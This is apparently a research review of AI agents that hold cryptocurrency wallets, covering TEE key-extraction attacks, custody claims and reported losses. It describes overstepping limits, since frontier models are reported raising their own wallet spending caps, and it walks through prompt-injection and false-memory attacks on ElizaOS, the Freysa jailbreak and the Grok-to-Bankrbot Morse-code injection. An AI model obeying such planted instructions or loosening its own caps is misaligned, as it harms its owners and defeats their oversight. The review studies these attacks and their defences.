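Version 20 gets the seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets it hashed 234 times. Someone who breaks version 20 would have to reverse a hash to sign as version 21, and nobody knows how to do that. But anyone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in the chip's startup code to run their own program on its security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the stored seed against reading but not properly against writing, and used this gap to work out the seed's value. Other researchers had extracted such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, but that method usually requires opening the case.

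An attacker who has the seed can make an outdated, compromised Milan machine look fully updated. A cautious key service would therefore refuse all Milan chips, including uncompromised ones. Shen and Qin reported the first flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first and published a notice about it after an embargo ended on May 12. Shen and Qin's results do not cover later generations, which may protect the seed better.

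They also describe software attacks that do not target attestation keys. In one, a malicious host hides code in configuration tables that the virtual machine reads at startup. Attestation does not cover those tables, so the report is genuine even though the host's code is running inside the TEE. Reading all of an agent's published program would not reveal the host's code.

### Networks close their doors

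Secret Network says its 1.22 upgrade already included protective measures when the WireTap researchers published, and that its users' data and funds are safe. It now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are in Azure. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds the same pattern in other networks. Every network that published a response already had controls on who could host or added them, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. These controls, which the WireTap researchers had recommended, matter because ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so a report from a commercial hosting company looks the same as one from a garage.

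Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort to add the missing information, called Proof of Cloud, in which people check that particular chips are held by a particular provider. Phala also supports it. When the review appeared, Proof of Cloud had no register that the public could query. Intel had specified a way for a hosting company to sign a chip's identifier but had not yet released the tools. A factory reset would give the chip a new identifier, so a report forged under the old one would no longer match a current signature.

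One reader of the review asked whether this simply means trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its author replied that large cloud companies keep the machines out of attackers' hands today, and that signed statements from smaller hosts could later spread that trust more widely. Having more hosts run the same program helps catch false results, since one honest host can expose them, but it doesn't protect a key they all hold, because any dishonest host can leak it.

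Restricted hosting also conflicts with key continuity for an agent without an owner. If the agent's contract allows any machine, a forged one may get its key. Limiting the contract to approved hosts means somebody has to maintain the list, and that person could add a machine they have already compromised.

Networks can rotate a root key that may have leaked, but anyone who copied the old key can still read old data and spend from any ordinary wallet that its owner has not yet emptied.

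### "No human can access the key"

Developers who say this about an agent are usually describing its code, which contains no command for exporting the key. The experiments show that the host may be able to get the key even without such a command, so the claim also depends on who has the machine and whether they can be trusted not to tamper with it. If the host is anonymous, outsiders have no good reason to believe the claim.

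None of the experiments measured how often hosts steal keys. Extracting a key in a laboratory takes skill, and many hosts may have neither the skill nor the desire to do it. But a lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that theft is rare, because thefts could be hard to recognize. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a payment signed with a stolen key looks on the blockchain like any other payment by the agent, so an operator who found $50,000 missing might well blame a malicious web page.

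The same attacks could also help depositors recover money from a sealed agent. If a bug prevents the agent's program from ever paying out, a host with the machine still running might extract the key and return the money. A sealed key on today's servers is therefore sometimes recoverable, but the depositors would have to trust a host who could just as easily keep the money.

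## Tests and reported losses of agents with wallets

An attacker who can persuade an agent to sign a bad payment does not need its key. Researchers have tested how often this persuasion works. A few operators have also described real losses, including one of about $450,000 in which nobody attacked the agent.

### False memories

The agent framework ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, in a separate plugin that signs the transfers the model requests. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, found that this separation worked but that they could still take the agent's money. They gave an ElizaOS agent an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, then replied to one of its posts with a request to send 0.001 ether to their other account. The agent paid, first in test tokens and then in real ether.

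The researchers stopped this attack by labelling text from X as data and instructing the model not to obey anything in it. But ElizaOS keeps one shared record of its conversations with every user on every platform, and shows parts of it to the model as background. On Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message containing a forged stretch of conversation, followed by a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test tokens to the researchers' address.

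Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking recent prices and placing a trade, with 564 attacks on them. Each attack had two versions, one with the attacker's text in a tool's output and one with it in a summary of the agent's own past actions. The researchers made the tool version more insistent and had it address the model and the user by name, which should, if anything, have made it more likely to succeed. They tested four models with default instructions, with instructions that warned about harmful content, and with instructions that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, pooled over all the tasks.

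| Model | Tool output, default | Tool output, confirmation required | False memory, default | False memory, confirmation required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 18% | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 5% | 95% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% | 78% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 1% | 75% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed instructions in a tool's output, but it followed three-quarters of the false memories. Even with the warning about harmful content, it followed about half of them. This is probably because a model has reason to distrust a web page but treats a record of its own actions as true.

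Requiring confirmation stopped much of the agents' ordinary work, although it looks like the best of these defences. Without any attack, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the default instructions and only 25 when it had to ask first, presumably because the benchmark had no user to answer. Some of the fall in successful attacks therefore came from agents carrying out fewer actions of any kind.

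Retraining worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. On simpler, one-step tasks, the attackers' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or 2 attacks out of 121. However, the training data included attacks of the same general kind, and the test did not include new attacks designed to get around the training.

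### Newer models

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test of two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, each operating a wallet through ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained a trap, such as an invoice with a swapped address. Opus fell for one, a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) in the documentation it was reading. Haiku fell for the bridge too and, by its own account, tried to act on two other traps before a safety filter blocked it. The experimenters had told both models, truthfully, that the blockchain was a test system, and think this may have made them more careful. It could also have made them less careful, since no money was at stake.

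Two agents missed the fake bridge, but an allowlist blocked the deposit to it. The experimenters' own guard, a program outside the model that checks each transaction before the wallet signs, also blocked it. When the experimenters scripted an equivalent deposit and asked a language model to judge it, both versions of the judge approved. Patlan and colleagues are wary of allowlists because they are awkward for people who often pay new addresses and useless if an attacker can edit them, but a simple one worked in this test.

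Agents also remain vulnerable to false memories. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) found that text in an email could enter a personal agent's lasting memory without the user noticing. This happened with every model and framework tested, and existing defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports attack success rates of 59.6% to 73.3%, depending on where in a document the attacker put the instruction. Planted memories could still work after many harmless exchanges, though the attacks in that study leaked private data and did not move money.

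*MAFIA* (2026) objects that outsiders can rarely write directly to a deployed agent's memory. This is fair of the benchmark by Patlan and colleagues, which plants the false memory for the attacker. Its percentages measure what happens once the false memory is in place, and attackers may not often get that far. But Patlan and colleagues also describe a Discord attack that needed only an ordinary message, and people have reported memory poisoning in Spore.fun, a live experiment with agents that fund themselves.

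### Paying to fool an agent

Freysa, an agent launched in November 2024, held a pot of ether and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever got it to release the money could keep it. Most of each fee went into the pot, and the fee started at about $10 and rose with each message. After 481 messages had failed, the 482nd got the agent to release the pot by telling it that its function for sending money out was for accepting money. The sender won about $47,000. The organisers held further rounds, including one in which players had to get Freysa to say "I love you".

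An agent that gives in to one message in 482 may sound safe. But if each message independently has that chance of success, the chance that at least one of 482 messages succeeds is

1 − (481/482)^482 = 63%.

The real players could also read earlier attempts and learn from them, so later messages were probably better than early ones. They had to pay for each attempt, whereas attackers can try for free against an agent that reads replies on social media.

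Spending caps and session keys are meant to limit the damage when one of these attempts succeeds. However, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten frontier models raised their own wallet's spending cap in at least one run. A limit works only if the agent cannot change it, so an owner should approve increases with a key or device that the agent cannot use.

### Owockibot publishes its keys

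In February 2026, an agent called Owockibot published its own private keys, and its wallet lost about $2,100.

A signing service that never releases the key would have prevented this loss, because the agent could not have published a key it could not read. The agent might still have published its credential for the service, but the operator could have cancelled the credential and kept the account. With a contract account, anyone who found the published key could have spent only up to the agent's daily cap until the owner revoked the key.

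### Lobstar Wilde gives away 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde is the agent that Marino and Juels describe as sending $450,000 by mistake. Its operator, Nik Pash, gives the fullest account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026 he gave the agent an X account and $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 52 million tokens, about 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and gave it to people who begged in replies to its posts.

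Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a limit of 200 characters. Pash had to start a new session, which kept the agent's files but not its conversation. The agent had never written its token balance to a file. It read transcripts of its old conversations and resumed its old habits. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook them for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

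The agent got none of the tokens back. But the mistake attracted publicity, people traded the token more, and the agent received a fee on every trade. Pash writes that the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

Neither a TEE nor splitting the key among copies of the agent would likely have prevented this mistaken transfer. A contract account with a spending limit could have helped if the limit covered this token, but an owner who sets a cap in SOL or dollar tokens may not think to include tokens that strangers later send to the wallet.

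A one-day time lock on any transfer of more than 10% of the agent's balance in a token would have worked better. The intended gift, less than 0.1% of the balance, would have gone through at once, and Pash would have had a day to cancel the transfer of all 52 million tokens.

### What the tokens were worth

Pash's figure of $450,000 is a paper value, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. ForkLog valued the same transfer at about $250,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the tokens had a paper value of about $441,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them all for about $40,000.

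A gap this large is possible because few people stand ready to buy such tokens. Much of the trading goes through pools, which are contracts that hold both tokens and money. In the commonest design, the number of tokens times the amount of money stays constant. If a pool holds x tokens and y dollars, the price is y/x, and someone who sells n tokens to it receives, ignoring fees,

n × y / (x + n).

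Suppose that a pool holds 5.2 million tokens and $44,100. The price is about 0.85 cents, which gives 52 million tokens a paper value of $441,000. But a person who sells them all to the pool gets only

52 × $44,100 / (5.2 + 52) = about $40,100,

with the token amounts in millions. The pool had only $44,100 in it, so no seller could have got more. These pool sizes are made up to fit the two reported figures, and the real recipient may have sold in stages or through several pools. Still, $40,000 is probably a better estimate than $450,000 of what the agent gave away.

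### A payment bot obeys Grok

Bankrbot makes cryptocurrency payments on instructions posted to X. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained an instruction to Bankrbot, which sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had first given the wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers.

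Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, the figure given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr's founder says that about 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported the case. A group representing DRB holders says the attacker offered to return the funds only after the community had found out his personal details.

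In this case an agent was deceived, though the danger came from combining two programs that were harmless separately. Grok translated a message, which is ordinary work for a chatbot, and Bankrbot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankr says that it does not hold the wallet's keys and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. The attacker never controlled that account, but anyone who could influence what Grok posted could spend the wallet's money.

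Neither model had access to the key, so storing it more safely would not have prevented the payment. An allowlist of recipients would have blocked the payment, and a spending cap would have reduced it. Bankr's documentation describes allowlists, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. But somebody has to turn such controls on, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. A company that creates wallets for accounts whose owners may not be paying attention should probably set strict limits by default.

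Bankr's developers had once made the bot ignore Grok's replies for this reason, but they left out that protection when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block on Grok's account, but another chatbot that posts in public could present the same danger.

If the DRB group is right, most of the money came back only because people identified the attacker. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a more dependable arrangement in which an agent's provider deposits money in a smart contract and promises, for example, that the agent will never pay more than a set amount or pay anyone outside an approved list. If an independent verifier finds from signed logs that the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user.

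In tests on three benchmarks, this system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations, and 79.8% when the agents kept better-structured records, with a false-positive rate of about 7%. The payout is fixed in advance, so it might cover only a small part of a large loss. The payout would also have done little for Pash, because he was in effect his own agent's provider.

### Repeating the losses in a simulation

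In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents, including the Lobstar Wilde and Grok transfers, as offline simulations. Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did not repeat either transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeated both. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes.

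This conclusion is too strong, because by the paper's own calculation a simulation with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% or 20%, depending on the number of runs. The paper also seems to attribute the Lobstar Wilde transfer to a token amount in the wrong unit, whereas Pash blames a balance that the agent had forgotten. If Pash is right, the simulation may have tested a different mistake from the one that caused the transfer.

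Their results on defences are more informative, though they cover deleted files and leaked data as well as payments. With checks on the agent's tools, such as allowlists and spending caps, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%). When the researchers adapted the incident to get around the check, the figure rose to 98 of 352 (28%). In one case, a filter blocked certain file locations, so the researchers put the data elsewhere. A cap that a blockchain enforces on every transfer of a token is probably harder to evade than such a filter.

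Asking the user to confirm each risky action prevented all harm in 135 sessions. The user was simulated and approved only what the task required, whereas a busy person answering many requests a day might be less careful. One of OpenAI's models completed 26% of its tasks with confirmation, compared with 40% without any defence. Tracking where the information behind each action came from prevented all harm in 141 sessions and let most tasks finish. Adapted attacks got past it in 3 of 62 sessions. This method would suit the Grok case, where the order to pay came from a stranger's post.

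### Why the cases give no failure rate

Nobody knows how many agents have wallets or how many payments they make without trouble, so the rate of losses is unknown. Three losses would be 0.3% of 1,000 agents but 0.0003% of a million. Some losses also go unreported, because an operator who carelessly loses $2,000 has little reason to announce it. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, already had thousands of followers, and its post about its mistake reached 600,000 views.

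Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their catalogue of 199 incidents, of which only ten concern payments or trading. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the attacks in the catalogue, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Operators and users reported 72 incidents that caused harm in practice, of which only two were prompt injections and 62 involved no attacker. However, the most common harm was lost data, in 32 of the 72 incidents, and a stranger usually gains nothing by tricking an agent into deleting files. Attacks may be more common against agents with wallets, because a stranger who tricks one can keep the money.

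## Agents launched as holders of their own keys

Since 2024, several developers have launched agents and announced that the agents own their wallets. Most of these developers gave up much less control than the announcements suggest. Control here includes the power to use the key, read it, replace it, revoke it and stop the program. In every case documented well enough to judge, somebody could still stop the program.

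### Truth Terminal

The artist Andy Ayrey launched Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, as performance art in June 2024. Its provocative posts drew a large audience, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin. GOAT, a token associated with the agent, peaked at a market value of about $1 billion that December. Even papers that share authors differ on how independent the agent was. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, write that the agent issued GOAT itself, while Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, write that fans launched it.

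Hu, Liu and Rong also describe Truth Terminal as independently managing its X account and wallet. The AI company Nous Research instead says that people copied the model's output and posted it by hand, and that the creator held the private key and the X account as well as the AI. Nous Research was promoting its own agent at the time, so it had a reason to stress the contrast.

However, Ayrey's later plans support Nous Research. By then the agent's tokens were worth millions of dollars, and Ayrey considered a charitable trust that would own them, with a board of trustees to guide the agent's development. Putting the tokens into a trust would require transferring them, which suggests that Ayrey could use the key.

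Ayrey therefore seems to have given up none of the five powers. The trust would have passed some of them to other people, but only if the tokens moved to a new address. If the trustees had taken over the old key, they could not have known whether Ayrey had kept a copy.

### TEE_HEE

Later in 2024, people from Nous Research and the blockchain groups Flashbots and Teleport launched TEE_HEE, also known as tee_hee_he. They wanted to prove that no person was behind its posts, so they ran its program and kept its memories and accounts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel server.

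The wallet was the easy part. The program generated an Ethereum key inside the TEE and had no command for sending it out. The X account was harder, because it already existed and the developers knew its password. They handed it over like this:

1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option.
2. The program checked that the account had no recovery option, generated a new password inside the TEE and changed the old one to it.
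3. It logged in to X through a browser, set another new password there and linked the X account to the email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token for posting through X's programming interface, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

After step 3, the developers knew only passwords that no longer worked. Right after the password change, the hardware produced an attestation that included the name of the X account. A valid attestation containing that name therefore showed that the published program had completed the takeover.

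Nous Research's announcement made this unnecessarily hard to check. It has "TODO" in place of the links to the attestation file and the two program images, although a link at the end leads to the measurement. Probably very few of the agent's followers checked.

The developers' custody claim was sound for the wallet but weaker for the rest of the agent. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, and the developers acknowledged that they trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Neither X nor Cock.li could spend the ether, but X could suspend the agent's account, and whoever ran Cock.li's servers could presumably have requested a password reset from X and read the email.

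The arrangement was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program printed the account credentials to a log so that the administrator could take the account back or give it to another AI. The announcement describes the release of these credentials but does not mention the wallet key. If the program did not release that key, the developers got the X account back but not the ether, and any ether still in the wallet would have become unspendable once the machine shut down permanently.

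During those seven days, the developers kept only one of the five powers, the ability to stop the agent. It ran on a single machine, which they noted they could unplug. The 2025 attacks on Intel's servers suggest that someone with physical access to the machine might have been able to extract the key or forge the attestation, but there is no sign that anyone did.

### Spore.fun

Seven days is too short to learn whether an agent can support itself, but Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala launched on December 25, 2024, ran for months. Its agents had to pay for their own hosting and could produce successors. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the first agent from between January and April 2025, of which 16,268 were replies. They also traced the agents' transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the core developers.

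Each agent ran on the ElizaOS framework inside a TEE rented from Phala. It created its own X credentials there, issued a token through Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens on Solana, and posted to attract buyers. Its treasury was meant to cover the rent. The test of success was the token's fully diluted valuation, the latest price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist. When the valuation reached $500,000, the program created a child with its own wallet, its own token and a copy of the parent's settings, with random changes to, for example, how often it posted. As with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, a valuation of $500,000 did not mean anyone could have sold the tokens for that amount.

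*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that people who held the parent agent's token voted on the character and purpose of its children, although the project's slogan was that only AI may create AI.

The first agent produced two child agents, called Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped, but the first agent was still running after almost five months. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

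Snipers caused much of the trouble. These traders or bots watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought the first tokens in the same block, leaving ordinary buyers with little. The developers' first patch spread the money over seven candidate launches, but it also hurt legitimate buyers, who complained. A later version started several launches in turn, abandoned any with suspicious buying, and published the token's address only when the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey, though in this case people wrote the defences.

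Parent agents launched their children's tokens, so to make the patches, the developers must have been able to change how a parent's program worked. On Phala's systems, that power can be enough to get the wallet key. One developer of Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that developers had no access to the agent's email or X account, and that a single key, a group of signers or a vote could govern updates. A group or a vote would mean the developers had given up the power to read the wallet key on their own, but whoever held a single update key could probably have taken the money.

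### How a Spore.fun agent stopped

The same developer said that the team had added a kill switch, which made the server stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong describe a different rule, under which an agent destroyed itself if it failed to reach $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, and its remaining money went to a common treasury. Chaffer and colleagues recorded another version in January 2025, in which an agent died when its valuation fell below a certain level, and its money returned to its parent. The rules may have changed over time.

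A program that shuts itself down can sign one last transfer first. If the server stops it instead, the balance stays in a wallet that nobody can use until the key service issues the key again.

Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will. Phala also collected the rent, so it could have kept a bankrupt agent running for free or shut down one that paid. The first agent's survival therefore depended on Phala's choices as well as the agent's income.

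X had power over the agents too. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. It also requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its API. This would be awkward for an agent like TEE_HEE, whose program removed any phone number so that nobody could use it to recover the account.

### The poisoned memory

Every reply and mention that a Spore.fun agent received went into its memory inside the TEE and influenced its later posts. According to Hu and Rong, trolls repeated a derisive phrase until the agent repeated it too. The developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said people flooded the agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent acted as though it owned that token. The two accounts may describe the same incident, and neither mentions stolen money.

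The program saved whatever the trolls sent it, so they did not need to break into the TEE. For an agent holding $114,072, this is a more serious problem than being insulted, as the tests of ElizaOS with false memories showed.

### Agents said to pay their own way

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced "the first AI" to fund its own existence, improve itself and replicate without human intervention, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. The agent, Automaton, is an open-source template. Bankless reports that its program monitors its wallet, economises when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero.

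Automaton buys its computing from Conway Cloud. In the project's introduction, Sigil Wen defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator, and also reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud. An automaton there pays its own creator, who could presumably switch it off. Unless the servers use TEEs, whoever runs them can probably also read the automaton's key. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out that automatons also depend on the centralised companies that run the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The template sets out what happens when an automaton runs out of money, but this doesn't show that any automaton has covered its own costs.

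The same month, Molty21, an agent belonging to the developer Roland Bewick, rented a server with bitcoin, bought credits for a language model and started a second agent on the server. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that no human intervened, though Molty21 spent what the article calls its pocket money. It paid from a wallet made by the company Alby, through a protocol that connects wallets to other software, so it may have had permission to request payments but not the key itself. The second agent then worked on Alby's marketing.

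*We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) reports that a smaller experiment dropped two of its four agents, which cut its computing costs to about one euro a day. On May 2, 2026, its wallet held 113.89 USDC and a little ether, enough for about 113 days of running costs if a euro is worth a dollar, or 99 days at $1.15 to the euro. Without new income or another donation, the money would run out in August.

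### What 66 dead agents cost

The most detailed figures come from a platform called build or die. Its users gave an agent a goal, a deposit, a rented machine and a wallet on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. The platform deducted the cost of the machine and the model from the deposit. Agents could earn money selling small services through x402, often for one cent per request.

build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight agents that had spent the most. In April 2026 all eight were 37 days old, and together they had spent $51.73. The busiest of the paid services, bridge-tracker, had handled 32 requests at a cent each. Its agent had therefore earned 32 cents at most and spent $6.96. To break even it needed about 19 paid requests a day, and it got fewer than one.

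Somebody seems to have covered the shortfall by putting $15 into each agent, with customers adding one cent per request. The agent contract-reader had 20 requests and a deposit of $15.20, and price-feed had 19 requests and a deposit of $15.19. The platform advertises that agents able to cover their costs run indefinitely, but none of these eight comes close to covering its costs.

The platform's showcase agent, theking, made 49 paid sales to other agents in 26 days, worth about 49 cents at its advertised price. That money probably came mostly from the other agents' owners. In *build or die*, the maker's launch post, Raven mentions a more expensive agent that spent $11 a day on a Claude model and did not last a week. At a cent per request, it would have needed 1,100 sales a day to cover that.

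Owners could still stop their agents, and some did. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 dead agents. Of the first 20, six are labelled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed". One of those five, paid-api-2, had just made its first sale.

When a deposit ran out, the owner had 24 hours to add money before the platform released the agent's machine. The platform kept the wallet, and according to its description, any remaining funds could still be moved. If funds can move after the machine is gone, somebody other than the agent can use the key, so the agents did not have exclusive custody of the wallets in their names.

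The platform, build or die, has since stopped. Its *Live Bots* once showed 14 agents running, each with its own machine and wallet. The home page now reads "Season One is offline" and has a question for visitors about whether it is worth another season. Even an agent with money left in its deposit would have stopped when the platform did.

### What a few public projects can show

TEE_HEE shows that a program can take over an ordinary social media account and lock out the people who set it up. Spore.fun shows that software can issue a token, attract buyers and start a successor with its own wallet.

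A public ledger cannot show that an agent controls a wallet, because a payment Ayrey signed would look the same as one Truth Terminal's program signed. The same is true of the agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* whose weights derive from its key, because its operator can read that key.

Posts also don't show where a decision came from. Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their children's design, Adam rejected human involvement and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination" and attribute it to two weeks of different experiences on X. But language models often answer the same question differently. If each agent had a 50% chance of accepting the proposal, two agents with identical experiences would disagree half the time. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) propose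 that researchers should trust such a result only if it persists when incidental details of the set-up change, which a single pair of agents cannot show.

The survival figures are also weak evidence. All 13 descendants of the first Spore.fun agent stopped, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if each had an independent 21% chance of lasting until May 2025. Their chances were not independent, because they shared a framework, a host and a market for joke tokens. One bad month in that market could have stopped several of them.

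These projects are also unlikely to be typical. Phala rents out TEEs, Alby makes wallets and Conway sells computing, so each had a commercial reason to publicise an agent that used its product. Attention also brought in money. Andreessen gave $50,000 to an agent that was famous for being unusual, and agents are unlikely to receive similar sums once many of them are asking for money on X.

Less famous projects look worse. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* describes research by IC3, a group that studies blockchains, on more than 1,900 projects. Most of the agent platforms showed no clear evidence of trading autonomously, although their tokens were worth more than $3 billion in total. Token holders had lost $191.7 million. Coin Insider's *Crypto and AI Are Far From Meaningful Integration, IC3 Survey Concludes* reports that, in a separate survey,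 IC3 classed the claim that a wallet makes an AI autonomous among several popular claims that are either false in their strong form or unsupported.

Some developers may have built what they described without making it possible to check, so a lack of evidence does not prove that people were secretly trading for all those agents. To settle the matter for any one agent, its developers would have to publish a current attestation, its hosting bills, the source of its income, and the names or addresses of everyone who can change its code or turn off its machine.

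## What builders say about giving up control

A developer who seals a key inside an agent also gives up the chance to recover the money. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues asked people who build or study such agents why they would accept this and what worries them about it. The study draws on 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and 10 public recordings.

### Whom the researchers asked

The interviewees included two developers at decentralised cloud companies, a game developer, a manager at a finance company, the creator of a blockchain social app and an academic. The researchers emailed known developers of these agents and followed up referrals from the first interviewees. The recordings include talks by Vitalik Buterin and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS, at a 2025 Ethereum summit. One researcher listed themes from three transcripts, refined the list with colleagues and sorted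 the remaining transcripts by theme.

Enthusiasts are probably over-represented among the interviewees. The emails would have missed people who considered sealing a key and decided against it, because they aren't known for having built such an agent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that referrals tend to lead to people with similar views, and some of the interviewees work for companies that sell the infrastructure.

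The interview questions may also have influenced the findings that trust was the main motive and that stopping the agent was a major worry. The interview guide includes questions about what role trust and privacy play in the decision to deploy an agent, and what happens if something goes wrong in a TEE "and you can't stop it".

Thirteen interviews can't show how common a view is, but they may capture much of the range. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports 18 interviews with software practitioners about the permissions they give ordinary AI agents. Few new themes appeared after the twelfth interview, and none in the last two. But the researchers deliberately looked for people with different roles and countries of work. People who recommend each other for interviews may run out of new things to say sooner, because they have already heard each other's opinions.

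### Reasons to give up the key

One reason builders give up control is to reassure investors. A developer at an organisation that researches blockchain risk said people trust these agents because the agent holds the private key, "so it won't be dumped". Dumping means selling a large holding at once, which drives down the price for other holders. If only an attested program can sign transactions, and its code never sells, the developer can't dump the agent's tokens.

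But the developer can still dump tokens held in another wallet. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), the source of the $191.7 million loss figure mentioned earlier, covers 11 agent treasuries and 925,323 holders of the associated tokens. The treasuries still had over $30 million in paper gains while the holders had collectively lost money. The top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. Emptied treasuries therefore don't explain most of the holders' losses, so sealing the treasury keys would probably have prevented little of the damage.

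Another reason is that an agent can keep applying a group's rules without staff. The creator of the social app said, "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy." This is a good argument for automation but a weak one for exclusive custody, because a contract account can let an agent sign at any hour while its owner keeps a key that overrides it. The same interviewee valued having votes and payments visible on the ledger, but any blockchain account provides that.

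Two participants valued that no single party could edit or manipulate the agent. This requires the developer to give up control, including over updates. Yet the Spore.fun developer, who called self-sovereignty the next level after autonomy, went on to say, "I need ultimate control over everything running inside the agent." It's unclear whether "I" meant the agent or its developer, so the quote could describe either self-sovereignty or its opposite.

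One of the cloud developers trusted AIs, saying that they "are not going to trick people like humans do". Two other participants were less sure, and warned that an agent with a wallet and a social media account could quickly mobilise people and money without any physical action.

Users may be more cautious than builders. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading and Investing* (2025) reports on a survey by the data company CoinGecko of 2,632 crypto enthusiasts. About 48.7% thought AI agents would generally be more profitable than humans at short-term trading, but only one in seven would trust AI with their portfolio. These figures don't separate distrust of the model from distrust of whoever runs it, and a sealed key helps only with distrust of the operator.

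### What worries them

The builders' main technical worry is that sealing an agent stops people from correcting its mistakes as well as from taking its money. Tomasz Stanczak, founder of the Ethereum software company Nethermind, said in a summit talk that ordinary contract code is strict, whereas agents built on language models hallucinate and make surprising decisions. The risk researcher compared the danger to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Agents on the social app had already posted material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

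One cloud developer saw this unpredictability as an advantage because a language model can adapt to changing social rules. That seems plausible for moderating a discussion, but unpredictability is much less attractive in a program that can irreversibly send $50,000.

Several participants worried about who would be liable. The risk researcher said of one token, "We didn't launch the coin", but added that the team controlled whether the agent ran and so remained legally responsible for it. This belief about the law may be wrong, but if other builders share it, they have a reason to remove their stop switches, since they may expect that giving up control would free them from liability.

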